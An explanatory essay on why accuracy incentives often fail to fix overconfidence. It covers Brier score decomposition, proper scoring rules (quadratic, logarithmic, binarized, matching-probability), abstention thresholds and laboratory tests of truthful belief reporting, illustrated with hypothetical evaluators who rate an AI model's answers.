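# Why Accuracy Incentives Often Fail to Restore Metacognitive Calibration

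## Calibration and what an accuracy incentive can change

Metacognition is a person's knowledge and judgment of their own thinking, including their confidence. Metacognitive calibration is how well that confidence matches accuracy. For example, well-calibrated people are right about nine times in ten when they say they are 90% sure. Psychologists have found miscalibration, most often overconfidence, in perception and general-knowledge tests and in medical and financial judgment. A common remedy is an accuracy incentive, which is a reward, penalty or scrutiny that depends on how accurate a judgment, or the confidence that goes with it, is. Whether such an incentive helps depends on what caused the miscalibration.

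Suppose an evaluator, Ruth, checks 100 answers that an AI model wrote and marks each one correct or incorrect. She says she is 90% sure every time, and 70 of her verdicts are right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, so Ruth would be calibrated if 90 of hers were right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds that share, which for Ruth is 20 percentage points. Resolution, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Ruth has none, because she is equally confident in both. Abstention means declining to give a verdict, or passing the case to someone else, because confidence is too low. If Ruth's employer tells her to abstain whenever she is less than 80% sure, she never abstains, and all 30 errors go through.

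Companies train AI models on people's ratings of the models' outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and pay red-teamers to look for failures. In the training data, a confident wrong rating looks the same as a correct one. An evaluator who never feels unsure also won't refer hard cases to someone better placed to decide them.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. Each of Ruth's right verdicts scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her average over 100 verdicts is 0.25.

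That figure mixes several things. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, apply to confidence a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

We compute the parts by first grouping the *N* judgments by stated confidence. Group *j* has *n*ⱼ judgments at confidence *f*ⱼ, and a share *c*ⱼ of them are right. The share right across all *N* judgments is *c*.

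- Uncertainty = *c*(1 − *c*)
- Miscalibration = the sum of *n*ⱼ(*f*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)², divided by *N*
- Resolution = the sum of *n*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *c*)², divided by *N*

Ruth has a single group, so her resolution is zero. Her uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and her miscalibration is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which gives 0.25 again.

Three colleagues are also right on 70 verdicts out of 100, so uncertainty is 0.21 for all four people, but the other parts can still differ widely.

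| Evaluator | Stated confidence and verdicts right | Overconfidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% on all 100, 70 right | 20 points | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Owen | 70% on all 100, 70 right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Petra | 90% on 50, 35 right; 50% on 50, 35 right | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Iris | 90% on 50, 45 right; 50% on 50, 25 right | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

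Owen is perfectly calibrated even though he has no idea which of his verdicts are wrong, because calibration only requires him to know his long-run success rate. Meteorologists use "reliable" for "calibrated", and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same point about weather forecasts, which are not difficult to make reliable if they don't also need resolution.

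Whether Petra is calibrated depends on the definition. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) compares the average judgment with actual performance, so Petra counts as calibrated because her average confidence equals her average accuracy. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) calls a measure of this kind "calibration-in-the-large" and distinguishes it from Murphy's term, which compares confidence with accuracy group by group. By Murphy's measure, Petra does as badly as Ruth, because she is right equally often when she says 90% and when she says 50%.

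Only Iris can abstain usefully. Under the 80% rule, she passes on 50 cases and makes 5 errors in the 50 she keeps. Petra also passes on 50 but makes 15 errors in the other 50, the same 30% error rate as before. Owen passes on all 100 cases.

An employer who knows Ruth's record can read her "90%" as 70%, which makes her ratings equivalent to Owen's, but no relabeling can make either person's ratings as informative as Iris's. Zhu and Ebert, who work on verifying weather forecasts, state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a quiz-taker who is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every error. Her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% throughout, but anyone who knew what her two ratings meant could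 identify every error. Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would raise her resolution further, but by the formula above it is already at its maximum.

Merkle and Hartman sum the Brier score over both outcomes, so the figures here must be doubled to compare them with theirs. Ruth would score 0.50. They also treat uncertainty as a property of the forecasting environment, which is reasonable for rain, but when the event is whether one's own answer is right, uncertainty depends on one's own skill. Suppose a bonus makes Ruth read more carefully, so that she gets 80 verdicts right while still saying 90% every time. Her Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.17, level with Iris's, and her overconfidence halves, but her resolution is still zero. Someone who sees only her Brier score or only her overconfidence figure can't tell whether the bonus improved her self-assessment or just her work.

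### Three sources of miscalibration

Ruth's 20 points of overconfidence could have come about in at least three ways, and the usual remedies act on different ones.

A person may report more confidence than she has. Perhaps she thinks 70% but says 90% because it sounds competent, or because nothing is at stake. Bröder and colleagues explain that economists distrust unpaid judgments as "cheap talk", while psychologists tend to assume that people are willing and able to answer truthfully. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* describes the overall level of confidence as under strategic control, meaning that people can choose where on the scale to answer. They can also report less confidence than they have. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who rates every answer low out of shyness, even though their insight is intact.

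The remedy for dishonest reports is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ruth believes 70% of every verdict, such a rule should lead her to report 70% each time, as Owen does, but change nothing else. If she privately doubts some verdicts more than others and has been rounding them all up to 90%, honest reports would reveal resolution she already had.

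She may instead believe her 90% because she has not thought about it. Paying her for correct verdicts is meant to make her work harder on the verdicts. It gives her no reason to think about her confidence or report it honestly, since the money does not depend on it. Paying her for accurate confidence is meant to make her consider a separate question, how likely she is to be wrong.

Accountability is also meant to raise effort. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define it by who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Under process accountability, an evaluator expects to answer for how she reached her judgment, which should encourage careful reasoning, while under outcome accountability she expects to answer only for whether she was right. Writing about intelligence analysts, they point out that such pressure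 can change how people think or only what they say they think. An analyst who knows the boss's opinion may shift her report toward it, so accountability can make reports less honest as well as more careful.

Finally, Ruth may be trying hard and reporting honestly but still have no way to detect her errors. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, argue that correcting a faulty intuition requires both attention and at least a rough grasp of the right rule. In their example, an investor is excited about a relative's idea for an online business. Reflection will reduce that excitement only if the investor sees that the failure rate of such ventures is relevant to this one. Similarly, an evaluator who knows no chemistry can read a fluent but wrong chemistry answer three times without becoming more doubtful.

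For some tasks, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Kruger and Dunning attributed unskilled people's inflated self-ratings to this overlap, with grammar as the standard example. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) reject that explanation but accept that weak performers have less information to base their confidence on. In the extreme case, as Fleming and Lau note, someone who guesses at random cannot tell right guesses from wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance.

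For this reason Fleming and Lau separate metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive *efficiency*, which is sensitivity relative to performance on the task itself. The measure comes from signal detection theory, where *d*′ ("d-prime") expresses how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that a person with ideal metacognition would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio of 0.7 means that the person has lost 30% of the evidence available for the decision by the time they judge their confidence. An incentive might recover some of that 30%, but it cannot supply evidence the person never had.

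Tetlock and Mellers make a similar argument about analysts who must decide which countries are building nuclear weapons. Some countries that are building them look like countries that are not, and analysts will make errors in these cases however strongly they are held accountable. Accountability can change which kind of error they make. Analysts with equal skill may set different thresholds for raising the alarm, and one who fears blame for a miss will accept many false alarms to avoid it. An organization that counted only misses would mistake that analyst's lower threshold for better judgment.

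When people lack the knowledge they need, training, feedback and better evidence address the problem directly. A stronger incentive may even do harm. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) warn in *Debiasing Decisions* that people who do not know how they are biased, or by how much, may apply the wrong correction, and do so more forcefully when more is at stake.

### When extra effort raises accuracy

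*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) examines how effort and knowledge interact, reviewing 74 studies that varied how much people earned for good performance. In the simplest economic view, people dislike mental effort but supply more of it for more money, and so perform better. Camerer and Hogarth call this effort "labor" and add "capital", which is what a person brings to the task, such as know-how, rules of thumb and experience, and "production", which is what the task requires. Pay improves performance only if it raises effort and the extra effort, given the person's capital, raises accuracy.

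Either link can fail. People who volunteer for studies often enjoy the work and may already be trying as hard as they can, so money adds little. On a very easy task, nearly everyone does well without an incentive. A very hard task requires capital that nobody can build up in an hour or two, so extra effort doesn't help. Extra effort can also hurt when a simple habit or formula gives the best available answer and a motivated person abandons it for something more elaborate. Pay should help most on tasks of moderate difficulty, such as recalling a list or coding words, which people can do but will do carelessly without an incentive.

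Capital can also stand in for labor. Camerer and Hogarth illustrate this with the problem of finding the cheapest route through a network of stops. A person can list every route and compare the totals or, if they know the trick, work backward from the destination and finish in a fraction of the time. Higher pay gets people to list more routes, but teaching them the trick may cost less.

The framework applies to confidence only if one treats judging confidence as a separate task. Ruth may have enough capital to get 70 verdicts right but almost none for spotting the 30 she gets wrong. A scoring rule that stops her from exaggerating her confidence would work differently, by displacing some other goal. Camerer and Hogarth discuss cases where money displaces a goal such as appearing generous, and they call this "fundamentally different" from inspiring effort or clearer thinking.

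Camerer and Hogarth acknowledge that their theory is loose. They chose many of the studies because they happened to know them, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay or a set of conjectures. The larger weakness is that almost any failure of an incentive can be explained afterward by calling the task too easy or too hard. The theory can be tested only if researchers judge the difficulty beforehand and measure effort separately, for instance by response times or pupil dilation. Camerer and Hogarth urge economists to measure effort directly, and they caution that laboratory experiments hold capital more or less fixed. Over months, a person with a reason to improve can practice, take a class or ask for advice, so short experiments may understate what incentives do at work.

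The prospect of a reward may also change how confident a person feels, an effect that falls outside this scheme because it involves neither honesty, effort nor knowledge. Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms. One is that people believe what they would like to be true. Higher stakes of any kind should then raise confidence, because people have more reason to want to be right. The other is that confidence depends on how pleasant the prospect is, so a possible gain should raise it and a possible loss should lower it.

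The two accounts differ on penalties. Suppose the second is correct and each incentive shifts confidence by five points. A bonus raises Ruth's confidence from 90% to 95%, and her miscalibration rises from 0.04 to about 0.06. A fine lowers her confidence to 85%, and her miscalibration falls to about 0.02. The fine would look like a successful remedy, although Ruth has learned nothing about which verdicts are wrong. The same fine would worsen an underconfident colleague's calibration.

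## What scoring rules guarantee in theory

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score or a payment. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to find out what people believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950.

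Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A flat bonus for each right verdict is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose Ruth, an evaluator, is paid this way and believes a verdict is 70% likely to be right. She earns the same whether she reports 51%, 70% or 90%, whereas under a strictly proper rule she would expect to earn the most by reporting exactly 70%.

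### The quadratic and linear rules

Let *p* be the probability that Ruth privately gives to her verdict being right, and *r* the probability she reports. The outcome *x* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quadratic rule pays one minus the Brier score:

Pay = 1 − (*x* − *r*)²

She expects to be right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so

Expected pay = 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

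Her report appears only in the last term, so reporting *r* when she believes *p* costs her (*r* − *p*)², which is zero only when *r* = *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the pay she loses because she is unsure, and no report can reduce it.

A linear rule looks simpler. It pays *r* if the verdict is right and 1 − *r* if it is wrong, which gives

Expected pay = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r*

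This is a straight line in *r*. It slopes upward when *p* is above one half, so the best report is 1, and downward when *p* is below one half, so the best report is 0. If Ruth believes 70%, she earns 0.58 on average by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar example with three outcomes. A forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and her pay is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She expects 0.54 if she is honest and 0.70 if she says sun is certain.

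An evaluator who chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" normally thinks her verdict is more likely right than wrong. A linear rule would lead her to state 100% confidence every time, which would make her stated confidence useless to her employer. Researchers have nevertheless used linear rules to pay people for their stated confidence.

Geometry explains why some formulas reward honest reporting and others don't. Under the quadratic rule, an honest person with belief *p* expects to be paid 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). Plotted against *p*, this is a shallow U-shaped curve, with a height of 0.75 at one half and 1 at either end. When she reports *r*, she chooses the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. The line's height at the right-hand end is her pay if she is right, its height at the left-hand end is her pay if she is wrong, and its height at *p* is her expected pay. The line lies below the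 curve everywhere except at *r*, so she expects the most when she reports her own belief. Savage proved in 1971 that every strictly convex curve yields a proper rule in this way, and that every proper rule comes from such a curve.

### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule scores the natural logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what happened. Ruth's score is ln *r* if she is right and ln(1 − *r*) if she is wrong, so

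Expected score = *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

The slope of this expression is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the peak is again at the honest report. Scores are never positive, but an employer can add a constant to them or multiply them by a positive number and the rule will still be proper.

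The logarithmic rule differs from the quadratic rule mainly in penalizing confident errors without limit. If Ruth is wrong after stating 90%, 99%, 99.9% or 100%, her score is −2.3, −4.6, −6.9 or minus infinity under the logarithmic rule, and 0.19, 0.02, 0.002 or 0 under the quadratic rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the logarithmic rule when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. A scheme that pays by this rule has to forbid reports at or near 0 and 100%, because nobody can collect an infinite fine.

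The public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use different rules to score their forecasters: the first uses the quadratic rule and the second the logarithmic one. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose an evaluator states 99.9% on 50 verdicts and gets 46 right, then states 50% on another 50 and gets 24 right. The quadratic rule puts her ahead of Owen, who says 70% throughout, by 0.835 to 0.79. The logarithmic rule puts her slightly behind him, at −0.62 to −0.61, because of her four very confident errors.

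### Paying in chances of a prize

These proofs assume that people care only about their average pay. A risk-averse person also cares about the gap between her pay if she is right and her pay if she is wrong, and she can narrow it by reporting a probability closer to one half. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that risk-averse people do this under every proper rule that pays the same for either outcome when the report is one half.

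The effect can be large. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure of each verdict, and her satisfaction with a payment rises with the logarithm of its size. Her best report under the quadratic rule is then about 78%. Since 70% of her verdicts are right, her measured miscalibration drops from 0.04 to about 0.007, although her confidence hasn't changed.

One remedy is to vary the chance of winning a prize and keep its size fixed. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose the following procedure:

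1. Ruth reports *r*.
2. The employer checks the verdict and computes her loss, which is (1 − *r*)² if she was right and *r*² if she was wrong.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. Ruth wins the prize if her loss is smaller than that number.

Her chance of winning the prize is one minus her loss, the same number the quadratic rule would have paid her. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, she should make winning as likely as possible, however she feels about risk. Hossain and Okui assume that she prefers winning to not winning and that her beliefs obey the laws of probability. They show that the method works even for some people who do not maximize expected utility.

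To see that an honest report is best, a person has to combine two layers of chance. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, give the example of someone who thinks an event is 80% likely. If she reports 80%, she has a 96% chance of winning a prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. She has to weight these chances by her belief, which gives an overall chance of 84%, and compare that with her overall chance under every other report.

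The matching-probability mechanism replaces that calculation with a choice between two bets. Economists also call it the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, after the authors of a 1964 method for finding out what a gamble is worth to someone. Burfurd and Wilkening (2018), in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, describe the version for beliefs. Applied to Ruth, it runs as follows:

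1. Ruth reports *r*, her probability that the verdict is right.
2. A computer draws a number *z* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If *z* is no higher than *r*, she wins the prize if her verdict is right.
4. If *z* is higher than *r*, she enters a lottery that wins the same prize with probability *z*.

Suppose she believes 70% but reports 90%, and the computer draws 80%. Her pay depends on a verdict she thinks is 70% likely to be right, when an honest report would have given her a lottery with an 80% chance. If she reports 50% and the computer draws 60%, she gets the lottery when she would have preferred her verdict. A false report never helps, and it hurts only when the draw falls between her report *r* and her belief *p*. That happens with probability |*r* − *p*| and lowers her chance of winning by |*r* − *p*|/2 on average, so the expected loss is (*r* − *p*)²/2.

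This argument holds whatever Ruth's attitude to risk, even if she does not maximize expected utility, but it assumes that she treats her own uncertainty like the known odds of a lottery. People who are ambiguity averse, meaning that they avoid bets with unknown odds, may report a lower probability than they believe. Burfurd and Wilkening add that people must understand the procedure thoroughly, or at least trust a researcher who tells them that accuracy is in their interest. To help people understand, some researchers describe the lottery as a bag of 100 chips, of which an unknown number are black and win the prize. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions of matching probabilities that Karni proposed in 2009. His "clock" version elicits beliefs more accurately, both in theory and in the laboratory, when enough participants are naive.

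Neither method works if Ruth has something else at stake. Suppose she also earns a bonus for each right verdict. If she is risk-averse, she will want a higher score when she loses the bonus, and she can get it by understating her confidence. Armantier and Treich's analysis of the quadratic rule implies that a bonus as large as the maximum score would lead her to understate her confidence whatever she believed. A risk-averse person who can also bet on the event at even odds will report exactly one half across a range of beliefs and act on those beliefs through the bet. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the belief of someone with an outside stake unless her utility function is known.

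*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* criticizes the usual assumption in proofs of honest reporting that people value only money. It finds that a desire for control distorts reports under matching probabilities. Someone who would rather have her payment depend on her own judgment than on a lottery can make this happen more often by overstating her confidence.

### An honest report of a wrong belief

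Suppose now that every assumption holds and that Ruth believes each verdict is 90% likely to be right, when the true figure is 70%. She expects the quadratic rule to pay her 0.91 if she reports 90% and 0.87 if she reports 70%, so she has a reason not to report the calibrated figure. Every proper rule has this limit, because it makes it best for people to report their beliefs but does not make those beliefs correct.

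She does earn less because of the error. The table compares what she would earn under each rule by stating 90% and by stating 70%. For the two prize methods, it compares her chances of winning.

| Rule | Stating 90%, when right | Stating 90%, when wrong | Average at 90% | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Logarithmic | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | −0.61 |
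| Binarized | 99% | 19% | 75% | 79% |
| Matching probability | 99.5% | 9.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The linear rule pays her more for being overconfident. Under the quadratic rule, 20 points of overconfidence cost her 4% of the stake, or 0.4 cents on an item worth up to 10 cents. Over 100 items, she earns $7.50 instead of the $7.90 she would earn if she were calibrated.

The penalty for a small misreport is small because the rule squares the error. In an example from Danz and colleagues, a person who believes an event is 80% likely has an 84% chance of the prize if she reports honestly, 83% if she reports 70%, and 80% if she reports 60%. Their prize was $8, so misreporting by 10 points lowered expected earnings by about 8 cents. A taste for round numbers or a wish to hedge easily outweighs such a small loss. Someone who is 99% sure but reports 89% raises her chance of the prize from 2% to 21%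 if she turns out to be wrong, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if she is right. Danz and colleagues found that many people shade their reports toward the middle when they can see these payments.

Ruth's losses are also hard to notice. Compared with stating 70%, stating 90% earns her an extra 0.8 cents on each of her 70 right verdicts and costs her 3.2 cents on each of the 30 wrong ones, so she comes out ahead on most items. Her total is more informative if she remembers that she expected $9.10, which she would have earned had 90% of her verdicts been right. She fell short of that by $1.60, four times what she lost by stating the wrong figure. But to learn from the shortfall, she has to compare the two totals and blame her confidence rather than bad luck.

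### What larger stakes change

If an employer multiplies every payment by ten, the cost of misreporting also rises tenfold, to 4 cents on a $1 item. That might be enough to stop Ruth from saying 90% to sound competent when she thinks 70%. But if she believes 90%, reporting 90% is still her best choice, however large the payment.

Larger payments can make reports less honest when people dislike risk. Armantier and Treich show that the effect of higher pay depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike a gamble over a given fraction of their income. If relative risk aversion rises with income, higher pay pushes reports further toward one half, which happened when they raised pay tenfold in an experiment. If it falls with income, higher pay brings reports closer to beliefs. If it is constant, as in the example where Ruth reports 78%, the size of the payment doesn't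 affect reports.

Higher pay also gives people more reason to gather information. Under the quadratic rule, Owen, who says 70% every time, earns an average of 0.79 per verdict. Iris, who can tell her 90% cases from her 50% cases, earns 0.83. The difference of 0.04 equals her resolution. On 10-cent items, Owen would therefore earn 0.4 cents more per item if he learned what Iris knows. If that took an extra minute of reading per item, he would earn 24 cents an hour for the extra reading.

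*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies how much information people will buy. In its model, an expert estimates the probability that a biased coin will land heads, and she can first flip it as often as she likes for a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule makes her report her estimate honestly, but some rules make her flip more often than others. When flips are cheap, her average error shrinks only with the fourth root of the cost per flip. Under the quadratic rule, for example, the expected loss from an imprecise estimate after *n* flips is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so one more flip reduces that loss by an amount roughly proportional to 1/*n*². She stops when this gain no longer covers the cost of a flip. Paying her 16 times as much therefore buys about four times as many flips and halves her error.

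The quadratic rule may be a poor choice if the main goal is to motivate effort. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* after standard rules failed to motivate students who were grading each other's work. They looked for the rule under which becoming informed raises a person's expected reward the most, given fixed limits on payments. For a single yes-or-no question, the best rule in effect offers a choice between two bets that look equally good to someone who has made no effort.

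Suppose Ruth knows that 70% of her verdicts are right. Her employer could let her choose between a bet that pays 10 cents if her verdict is right and one that pays 10 cents if it is wrong and 5.7 cents if it is right. If she reads no further, each bet is worth 7 cents to her. If she could sort her verdicts as Iris does, she would take the first bet when she is 90% sure and the second when she is 50% sure, and average about 8.4 cents. The gain of 1.4 cents is more than three times the gain under the quadratic rule, but the employer learns only whether her confidence is above or below 70%. The employer also has to know her usual success rate in advance. When it is unknown, Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule does reasonably well, always coming within a constant factor of the best available rule.

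Any incentive of this kind depends on how much people expect to learn, so overconfident people undervalue the checking that might correct their overconfidence. If Ruth thinks she is 90% likely to be right, she expects that finding out for certain would raise her quadratic score by 0.09. If she knew the figure was 70%, she would expect a gain of 0.21.

### When to abstain

Many schemes do not ask for a probability and simply let people decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. Someone who believes her answer is right with probability *p* expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero when

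*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 0.75. Ruth believes 0.9, so she answers and expects to gain 0.6 points per item. Since she is right only 70% of the time, she averages 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 and loses 20 points over 100 items. Owen is equally accurate but knows he is below the threshold, so he skips every item and scores zero. Iris answers the 50 items she is 90% sure of and gains 30 points. Petra also answers 50, but she is right on only 35 and loses 10 points.

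Overconfidence does harm here only if the threshold lies between the belief and the truth, which for Ruth means a penalty between 2.33 and 9 points. With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 0.5 and she should still answer, although she overestimates her odds. A single penalty therefore tests confidence at only one threshold. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish that essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of such decisions at different thresholds. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule gives most weight to those near 0 and 1. The matching-probability mechanism draws one threshold at random.

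An employer who wants people to answer only above some confidence *t* can set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 4 points for an 80% threshold. Raising the penalty further won't make Ruth more selective, because she is equally sure of every answer. She answers all 100 items until the penalty reaches 9 points, and none above that. Iris, whose best answers are 90% likely to be right, would also stop answering above 9 points.

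## Laboratory tests of whether people report a known probability truthfully

When Ruth says she is 90% sure of a verdict, her employer cannot check whether she believes it. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling people the probability and asking them to report it. If a participant is told that an event has an 80% chance and then reports 70%, the gap must come from the payment, the wording of the question or confusion about the task, because the participant did not have to estimate the probability.

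Danz and colleagues used this design to test the binarized scoring rule, under which an honest report gives the best chance of a fixed prize. They argue that a rule should work in practice as well as in theory, and they set two modest conditions, both of which the binarized rule failed. People should report more truthfully when they know how the rule pays, and most people who choose directly among the possible payments should pick the theoretically best one.

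### Showing people the payments

Each participant, an undergraduate in Pittsburgh, saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw would select the red one. The first task in each of ten rounds was to state that chance on a slider, with an $8 prize at stake. The experimenters told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The five versions of the experiment, with about 60 people in each, differed only in what else participants learned about the payment:

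- Information: the screen showed the chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue, and updated both figures as the slider moved.
- Calculator: participants also had a tool that combined the two figures into one overall chance of winning.
- Description: participants read how the rule worked but saw no figures.
- Feedback: participants saw no figures at first, but after each round they learned what chance of winning their report had earned.
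- No Information: participants knew only the size of the prize and that accuracy gave them the best chance of it.

Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

| Version | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | Of these, moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
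| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1 points |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7 points |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

Showing participants the payments nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In the Information version, 15% of participants reported truthfully in all ten rounds, compared with 50% in the No Information version. Few of the false reports were accidental, since they missed the stated chance by 17 percentage points on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported matching results, with error rates above 40% under transparent incentives and 15% of participants consistently truthful.

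The extra false reports mostly moved toward the middle of the scale. Reports that strayed toward 50% were about five times as common with the payment figures as without them, while reports that strayed toward the nearer end of the scale rose only from 10.8% to 17.2%, which could be due to chance. In the Feedback version, false reports also rose as people learned about the payments, but in the last two rounds far more of them had moved toward the nearer end (27.5%) than toward the middle (8.7%). This version is therefore stronger evidence that the figures reduced accuracy than that they drew reports toward 50%.

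Several participants explained why they had chosen 50%, a report that gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. One, who described being risk-averse, "mostly stuck to that model". However, measured risk aversion did not predict false reports. By comparing the versions, Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the false reports on uneven chances to the task itself, about 25% to trouble combining the two chances of winning, and the other 37% to something else about the payments, perhaps a wish to hedge.

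For the second condition, the experimenters removed the question about beliefs. Another 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each pair offering the same chances of winning as one possible report under the binarized rule. The experimenters told them how likely the red ticket was to count. When that chance was 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one, and another fifth chose a pair too far toward the nearer end, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the chance was 30%, at most 43% did. These people had no assurance that any choice was best, which may be why their choices were more scattered than the reports in the main experiment.

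The problem extends to other payment rules. When Danz and colleagues repeated the comparison with the quadratic rule, 39.2% of reports were false with the figures and 25.6% without them. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, ran a similar test of the matching-probability mechanism with 99 people online. Participants who saw the full payment scheme and failed a quiz about it made false reports 23 percentage points more often than people who had not seen it. Those who passed the quiz did about as well as people who had not seen it. Explaining the payments took about two and a half minutes and did not make people spend longer on their reports.

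Nobody has yet published a full replication of the Pittsburgh experiment with new participants. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center. This makes an analysis error unlikely but provides no evidence from new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication: Belief elicitation and behavioral incentive compatibility*, registered a new experiment based on the odds of the UK National Lottery. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

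Like risk aversion, this pull toward the middle can make Ruth look better calibrated than she is. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the stated chance was 20% or 80%, reports were like a weighted average of that chance and 50%, with a 29% weight on the 50%. The same weighting would turn Ruth's 90% into about 78%. It would also make Iris, whose 90% is accurate, look underconfident.

When payment figures distort people's reports, they can also hide a difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which 142 students added numbers and then stated their chances of ranking first in a group of four. Without payment figures, men gave themselves a chance 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The samples were small, and the standard errors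 are large enough that the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

Danz and colleagues found that people reported most accurately when the figures for the incentive were withheld, but they are uneasy about recommending an incentive that works best when people don't understand it. They suggest asking simpler questions with starker rewards, such as whether a belief lies above or below a cutoff. An employer who wants Ruth to pass on any verdict below 80% could ask her only whether her confidence is above or below 80%.

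### Paid questions compared with unpaid ones

Everyone in the Pittsburgh experiment could win money, including the people who saw no figures. The results can therefore inform what to tell people about a payment, but they don't show whether an unpaid question would work as well. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper scoring rules outperformed improper ones and payment outperformed no payment. Those studies used different measures, including how close reports were to outcomes and how consistent they were with people's own actions, and the choice of measure matters.

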